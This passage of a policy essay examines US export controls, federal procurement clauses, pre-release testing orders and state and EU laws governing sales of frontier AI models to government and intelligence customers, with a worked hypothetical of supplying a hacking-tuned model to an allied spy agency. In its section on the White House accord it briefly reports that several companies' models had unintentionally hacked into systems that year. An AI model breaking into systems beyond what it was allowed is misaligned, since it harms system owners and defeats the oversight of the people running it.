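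The known cases are also a biased sample. A company may announce a delay because it looks responsible, but no company announces that it cut a test short. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg mentioned in September 2026 that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. The public heard about OpenAI's shorter testing in 2025 only because people talked to a newspaper. If a company releases a model too early and nothing visibly goes wrong, outsiders can't distinguish it from one that was ready.

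Some careful decisions, such as delaying a launch for a week to repair a filter, also rarely make the news. Nobody knows whether these are more common than quiet early releases, so a count of the public cases can't show how developers usually behave. Even less is public when the customer is an army or an intelligence agency, because an accident on a classified network may itself be secret.

Developers could make their decisions easier to judge by giving an outside auditor each planned launch date in advance, along with test results and any staff objections. The auditor could then count how often a company launched on time against its testers' advice, including when nothing went wrong.

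## The rules on selling AI to governments, and their gaps

No federal law requires a developer to get approval before it releases a model in the US or supplies one to the Pentagon. Other rules affect sales to governments, but officials wrote most of them for products that companies ship, such as missiles, chips and copies of software. Developers often supply AI as a service, with engineers to adapt it, and it can be hard to tell which rules, if any, cover that.

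### Selling abroad

American export law works mainly through lists. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps one for dual-use goods, software and technology. Whether a company needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the buyer and what the buyer plans to do with it. The State Department keeps a stricter list for weapons and other military items.

In January 2025 BIS added AI models to its list. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note that it exempted models whose weights were already public, and closed models less powerful than the best of those. BIS didn't want to keep American companies from selling what anyone could download. But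 if downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, many closed models would have become exempt soon after the rule first covered them.

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also warned cloud companies that they might be held partly responsible if they helped a foreign customer train such a model and the customer then exported it without a licence.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it remained law. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their sales against it. BIS formally withdrew most of the rule, including the control on weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No American export rule now singles out model weights.

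Some general rules still apply to weights. A company can't send them to embargoed countries or blacklisted buyers. BIS also forbids Americans to support the military intelligence agencies of certain countries, including China and Russia, even with advice alone. So an American developer couldn't legally carry out the "countries plan" that OpenAI reportedly discussed in 2017 if the bidders were those agencies. The law is much looser about governments that are neither embargoed nor on that short list.

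#### Access over a network

For years BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could apparently rent them in Malaysia or Singapore, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

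The November 2026 rule is meant to stop this. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million units of computing power, on BIS's scale, to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, which is very few for a frontier developer. A data centre that already provides more than the limit must get a licence within 90 days to continue.

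The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS now claims that a 2023 rule already prohibited some of this business, which will surprise companies that relied on its earlier advice. WilmerHale also points out that BIS had asked Congress for clear power over cloud services through the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress hasn't passed.

The new rule controls computing power rather than models, but it may also affect sales of models. WilmerHale warns chip suppliers to ask whether a data centre's customer is using the chips to provide AI models to a Chinese company. A large enough sale of model access to such a company might therefore require someone in the supply chain to get a licence. The rule does not restrict sales to an allied intelligence agency or to one in the Gulf.

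The Commerce Department took a broader view of its powers in June, when it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order treated logging in to a model as something export law could restrict. Anthropic complied, so no court ruled on whether the department was right. In practice, access over a network usually doesn't count as an export, but the department can decide to treat it as one. Developers can't plan around a rule like that, and it gives officials considerable leverage over them.

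#### Hacking tools and military help

Governments coordinate many of their export control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that includes Russia but not China. Members agree on what to control, and each decides which sales to license. In 2013 they added to the list software for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences to take data or run commands. Security researchers complained that the wording could restrict ordinary work on software flaws, and in 2017 the members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks.

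The American version of this control covers software "specially designed" or modified for such work. It probably doesn't cover a general model that can also write an attack program, but it might cover a version that a developer has retrained for hacking. Wassenaar's members were thinking of single-purpose products like Pegasus, and their definition is a poor fit for a model with thousands of uses.

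Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with companies that sell hacking tools. In 2025 more than 20 states supported a voluntary code of practice under which governments should regulate these companies and put their own use of such tools under proper oversight. The code could sensibly cover an AI model that an agency uses for hacking, but the states that drafted it had spyware and brokers of software flaws in mind.

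The State Department separately licenses "defence services". An American who helps foreigners to use, repair or modify an item on the military list needs permission, even if no goods leave the country. That list includes some software specially designed for intelligence work. In 2021 three former American intelligence and military personnel agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle charges that included hacking for the United Arab Emirates without this permission. In 2024 the department proposed to cover paid help with foreign intelligence activities, even when the help involves no listed item. A year later it had not adopted the proposal.

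### Terms of purchase for American agencies

A federal agency normally buys under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which requires it to advertise most purchases and let companies compete. For commercial software, it usually accepts the licence that other customers get, except where that conflicts with federal law. This default helps a developer that wants to restrict how agencies use its models, because its usage policy comes with the licence. Agencies can avoid the default by using prototype agreements or adding their own clauses.

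Congress lets the Pentagon use agreements called "other transactions" for prototypes, and most procurement law doesn't apply to these agreements. The two sides can negotiate almost everything, including who owns the results and what the Pentagon may do with them. If the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, the company can go on to full production without competing again. Bowne found that commercial AI firms prefer contracts like these, which they can negotiate quickly and revise as the work develops. He recommends that Congress let the Pentagon use them more widely.

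That would probably attract more developers, as he argues. But the same freedom that allowed Anthropic to get its limits into a Pentagon agreement also allowed the Pentagon to demand their removal soon afterwards. Because there were no standard terms to fall back on, the result depended on which side needed the other more.

#### The General Services Administration's AI clause

In March 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that would have gone into all its contracts for AI. It would have given the government a licence to use a model for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the model from refusing work because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies". The law firm Baker Botts pointed out that the clause would override vendors' safety policies, and that a 200-person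 company reselling a developer's model would have to guarantee that the developer obeyed every term.

Oddly, GSA's ban on refusals didn't require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer would apparently have had to switch off a filter that enforced its usage policy, but could have kept refusals trained into the model. The D.C. Circuit later took nearly the opposite approach, holding that trained refusals could make Anthropic a supply chain risk.

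The March draft also barred the developer's staff from reading government data except to run the service or respond to an incident. Agencies have good reasons to want this, since prompts can contain medical records or details of investigations. But it would have made it much harder for a developer to notice an agency breaking the developer's rules.

After protests from industry, GSA dropped the "any lawful" licence in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) says the revised draft limited the government's use of the AI to the purposes of each contract. GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause applies when an agency buys a language model, or a product in which one is a "material feature", and government data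 goes into or comes out of the model.

The final clause still takes precedence over a contractor's policies and terms of service where they conflict, as the law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A developer that wants to rule out a particular use should therefore negotiate that into the order itself rather than rely on a policy on its website. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the agency may test the model for bias, safety and anything else it chooses, and may stop using it at any time.

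The clause does give outsiders some new ways to check how agencies use models. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes a requirement that models working through several steps keep an audit trail, which the agency can consult, summarizing the steps they record. An inspector general could use that trail to reconstruct a suspicious search. Contractors must also disclose whether they have modified a model at a foreign government's request, which matters for developers that sell to several governments.

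GSA adopted the clause as an exception to its existing regulation, and still plans a formal rulemaking with public comment. The clause covers GSA's own contracts but not the Pentagon's prototype agreements, which include the sales that worry people most.

### What the agency may do with a model

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them, but the deputy secretary can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need. Congress has required annual reports on which weapons the Pentagon approves, which gives it oversight of the directive but does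 not limit what the directive allows.

The directive exempts some defensive weapons from the senior review, including ones that protect a base under an operator's supervision. Emil Michael's example of a laser shooting down drones over sleeping soldiers might therefore have needed no special approval if someone was supervising it. The directive also does not cover autonomous cyber operations or software that recommends targets to a human officer.

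A framework accompanying President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to remove humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. It also required agencies to assess the risks of their most consequential uses of AI and keep a list of those uses. These rules were a better safeguard than a promise in one company's contract because they would have applied to any model from any company.

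President Trump revoked the executive order behind the memorandum in January 2025 and told officials to review everything done under it. He didn't publicly cancel the memorandum at the time, but a president can easily discard one without announcing it, so it's unclear how much of the memorandum agencies still follow. In his January 2026 strategy, Pete Hegseth demanded models free of usage-policy constraints, which suggests that the Pentagon has other priorities.

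Surveillance law is more durable, since much of it comes from the Constitution and Congress. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get someone's past phone locations from a phone company. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act regulates intelligence wiretapping inside the US, while Executive Order 12333 governs most collection abroad. These rules mainly concern how an agency gets information, and place far fewer limits on what it does with information it already holds or has bought.

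None of these rules gives foreigners abroad much protection. Their own laws may make American spying illegal, but those laws are hard to enforce against an agency in the United States.

### Testing before release

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created the main federal testing scheme. Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. He had planned to sign a broader version in May but postponed it, reportedly after technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Under the order, the director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access before they supply other trusted partners, and may work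 with officials to choose those partners.

The NSA has the expertise for this job, but its own hackers would also gain from the head start. The order allows the parties to agree on restrictions on how the government uses a model during those 30 days, but it doesn't itself limit agencies to testing. A sentence forbidding them to use the model for operations during that period would have fixed this.

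The order rules out using its testing scheme to create a compulsory licence for new models. This reassured the industry only briefly, because ten days later the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market under export law, which the order does not change.

Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to give the US standards institute, NIST, access to major models for testing before and after release. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that these agreements did not include public reporting of results or cover every frontier developer. Google, xAI and Microsoft have since submitted models too, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, but each company can still decline.

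NIST also drafted guidance in July 2024 and January 2025 on managing the misuse of dual-use models. It recommends that developers estimate how a model could help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, protect its weights from theft, and release the model only once they have the risk under control. The advice is sensible but voluntary. It also mostly addresses misuse by criminals and hostile states, and offers little help to a developer with doubts about a lawful government customer.

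#### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of this. The controls are meant to stop models from unintentionally hacking into systems, which several of the signatories' models had done that year.

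The companies left themselves a lot of discretion. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no official auditor. It creates no legal duty, although the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. On 3 December they agreed on some dates with the administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to hire its auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the January date.

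If the companies keep to these dates, outsiders will be able to check whether each one has an auditor, but they may learn nothing about what the auditors find. The accord is about whether developers control their models, so it would not prevent a developer from supplying a well-controlled model to an agency that abused it.

More may follow, since Trump has also created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) dates the announcement to 4 October, so the report is due around the start of February.

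#### California, New York and the European Union

California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also tell the state about serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, but it doesn't approve releases or require an audit.

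The law covers catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. Its definition excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government". A developer must therefore tell Californians how it would stop a terrorist from misusing its model, but doesn't have to discuss what the Pentagon might lawfully do with it. An exclusion like this was probably unavoidable, because a state could hardly regulate the armed forces.

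New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. In November the state's attorney general set up a unit to enforce it. Both laws face opposition from the Trump administration, which wants a single national policy and has ordered officials to challenge state AI laws.

The EU's AI Act imposes the strictest duties. Companies that offer the largest models in the EU must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine them. But the act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because EU governments have always kept control of national security and would not let the EU inspect their intelligence agencies. If an intelligence agency and a bank use the same system, the exclusion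 covers only the agency's use.

### A sale to an allied intelligence agency

Suppose a developer in California has kept its best hacking model from the public. It agrees to supply the model to the signals intelligence agency of an allied EU country. The developer retrains a copy to refuse fewer hacking requests, sends the weights to the agency's closed network and lends the agency four engineers for a year. The agency plans to hack a hostile state's arms manufacturers.

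| Stage | Rule | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | Executive Order 14409 | Only if the developer volunteers |
| **Testing** | California's law | Yes, since supplying even one customer counts as a release, but the report can omit sensitive details |
| **Testing** | EU AI Act | Probably not, because the use is purely for national security |
| **Purchase** | US procurement rules and GSA's clause | No, they cover American buyers |
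| **Sending the weights** | 2025 control on weights | No, BIS has withdrawn it |
| **Sending the weights** | Control on intrusion software | Yes, if the retrained copy counts as specially modified for hacking |
| **Engineers** | Licences for defence services | Yes, if the retrained copy counts as a military item |
| **Use** | Directive 3000.09 and US surveillance law | No, they govern American agencies |
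| **Use** | Pall Mall code | Only as a political promise, if the country supports it |

Whether the developer needs a licence depends most on its retraining of the model. Neither export control would probably have applied to an ordinary commercial model, because it would not have counted as "specially designed". Because the developer adapted the model to hacking, it may need two licences. This makes some sense, since the retrained copy is more dangerous. But an unaltered model with few trained refusals might be almost as useful to the agency, and the developer could send it without asking for permission.

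The developer would need a licence for intrusion software even though its customer is an ally. BIS has an exception that covers many sales of cyber tools to friendly countries, but it doesn't apply if the seller knows that the buyer will use the tool on someone's systems without the owner's permission. Spying on a hostile state's arms industry is such a use. BIS would probably grant the licence, but only after an American official had reviewed the sale.

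The developer could avoid even this by keeping the model on its own computers and letting the agency log in. Under BIS's usual reasoning, the developer would then have exported nothing. This arrangement is safer in one respect, because the developer could watch for misuse and cut the agency off. But the agency would get the same help with hacking, and no government official would have approved the sale. A secretive agency might refuse to send information about its targets through an American company's computers, which presumably limits how much this gap matters.

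The engineers run the greatest personal risk. American law against computer hacking exempts the authorised work of American intelligence agencies, but not that of foreign ones. An engineer who helps an allied agency break into a computer could therefore be breaking American law, depending on where the computer is and what it's connected to. Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritise cases of hacking with AI. Prosecutors would be unlikely to charge someone for helping a close ally, but the engineer would be relying on their discretion.

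Almost no American rule applies to the model once it is on the foreign agency's network. The agency can use it against journalists at home if its own courts and parliament allow that. If the model finds a flaw in a widely used program, the agency can keep the flaw secret without going through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The developer could have prohibited these uses in the contract, but it would probably never learn of them.

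The results would be much the same for a Gulf monarchy that paid more. It isn't under an American arms embargo, and its agencies aren't on the list of foreign military intelligence services that Americans may not support. BIS would be less likely to license the sale of a hacking model to it, but the written rules wouldn't clearly require a licence for an ordinary frontier model. The main obstacle would be that the US government might learn of the sale and order the company to stop.

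### Proposals for reform

Congress could close several of these gaps by itself. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would require federal testing of the most advanced models before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that refused. The events of June 2026 somewhat weaken the usual objection that compulsory tests would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. Developers already risk having officials stop a release, and under a law they would at least know the standard in advance. A more serious problem is that the testers might want the models for themselves, so a bill should assign the testing to an agency that doesn't spy.

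The House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would have stopped intelligence and police agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get. Opponents argued that American agencies would lose access to data that foreign governments could still buy. That is true, but it better supports restricting data brokers than letting agencies buy records of Americans' movements in bulk.

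A statute on military use would be harder to write. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI supports legislation on the "highest-risk" military uses of AI, and asks which uses the company means. If Congress turned Directive 3000.09 into law unchanged, the Pentagon could no longer rewrite it alone, but officers would have to use definitions from 2023 in a field that changes every few months. Congress could avoid this by writing into law only the duties to review weapons and report waivers, and leaving the technical details to the Pentagon. Any bill this Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

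#### Publishing the contracts

The government could publish the part of each AI contract that limits use, along with any later changes and a statement of who controls the filters. Readers would no longer have to compare OpenAI's chosen extracts with a press report about Google. Officials would object that enemies could learn what a model will refuse to do and exploit those refusals. That might be true of a detailed list, but an enemy would learn nothing useful from a general ban on tracking Americans. OpenAI has already published its clauses on surveillance and weapons, and the Pentagon kept working with it.

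GSA's new clause could make such disclosure harder in civilian agencies. It defines "Government Usage Context", which covers records that reveal how the government works or what its priorities are. The definition is reasonable for an agency's prompts, but GSA should make clear that it doesn't cover the rules an agency has agreed to follow.

#### Protecting people who report abuse

Microsoft learned what an Israeli unit was doing on its servers only because someone talked to reporters. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect developers' employees who tell the government about security weaknesses or violations of the law. California's law already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Employees of intelligence contractors also have some protection if they go to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees.

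The main objection is that more protection could lead to more leaks of real secrets. Congress can largely meet this objection by protecting only reports to people with the right clearance. But under an "any lawful use" contract, an embedded engineer may see an agency lawfully do something the developer once promised the public it would never allow. Grassley's bill would not protect an engineer who reported this. A useful law would also protect reports of breaches of the contract and of limits the developer has announced publicly.

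#### Independent audits

The White House accord already commits six companies to using outside auditors, and OpenAI told California's governor in October that it would support a law requiring annual audits. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that finds too many problems. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, and they are useful mainly because the law sets their standards and lets regulators punish them. AI auditors have neither agreed standards nor a regulator, so a clean report doesn't mean much yet.

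Auditors hired by a developer also won't see much of what its government customers do. They could examine the model before it goes to a classified network and check whether someone has removed its refusals, but they would need security clearances and the agency's permission to find out how the agency then used it. Inspectors general already have the clearances and a legal right to the records, but they have few staff who understand AI, and a president can dismiss an inspector general. Congress could pay for the staff and require each inspector general to examine a random sample of their agency's AI use every year and send the findings to the intelligence committees.
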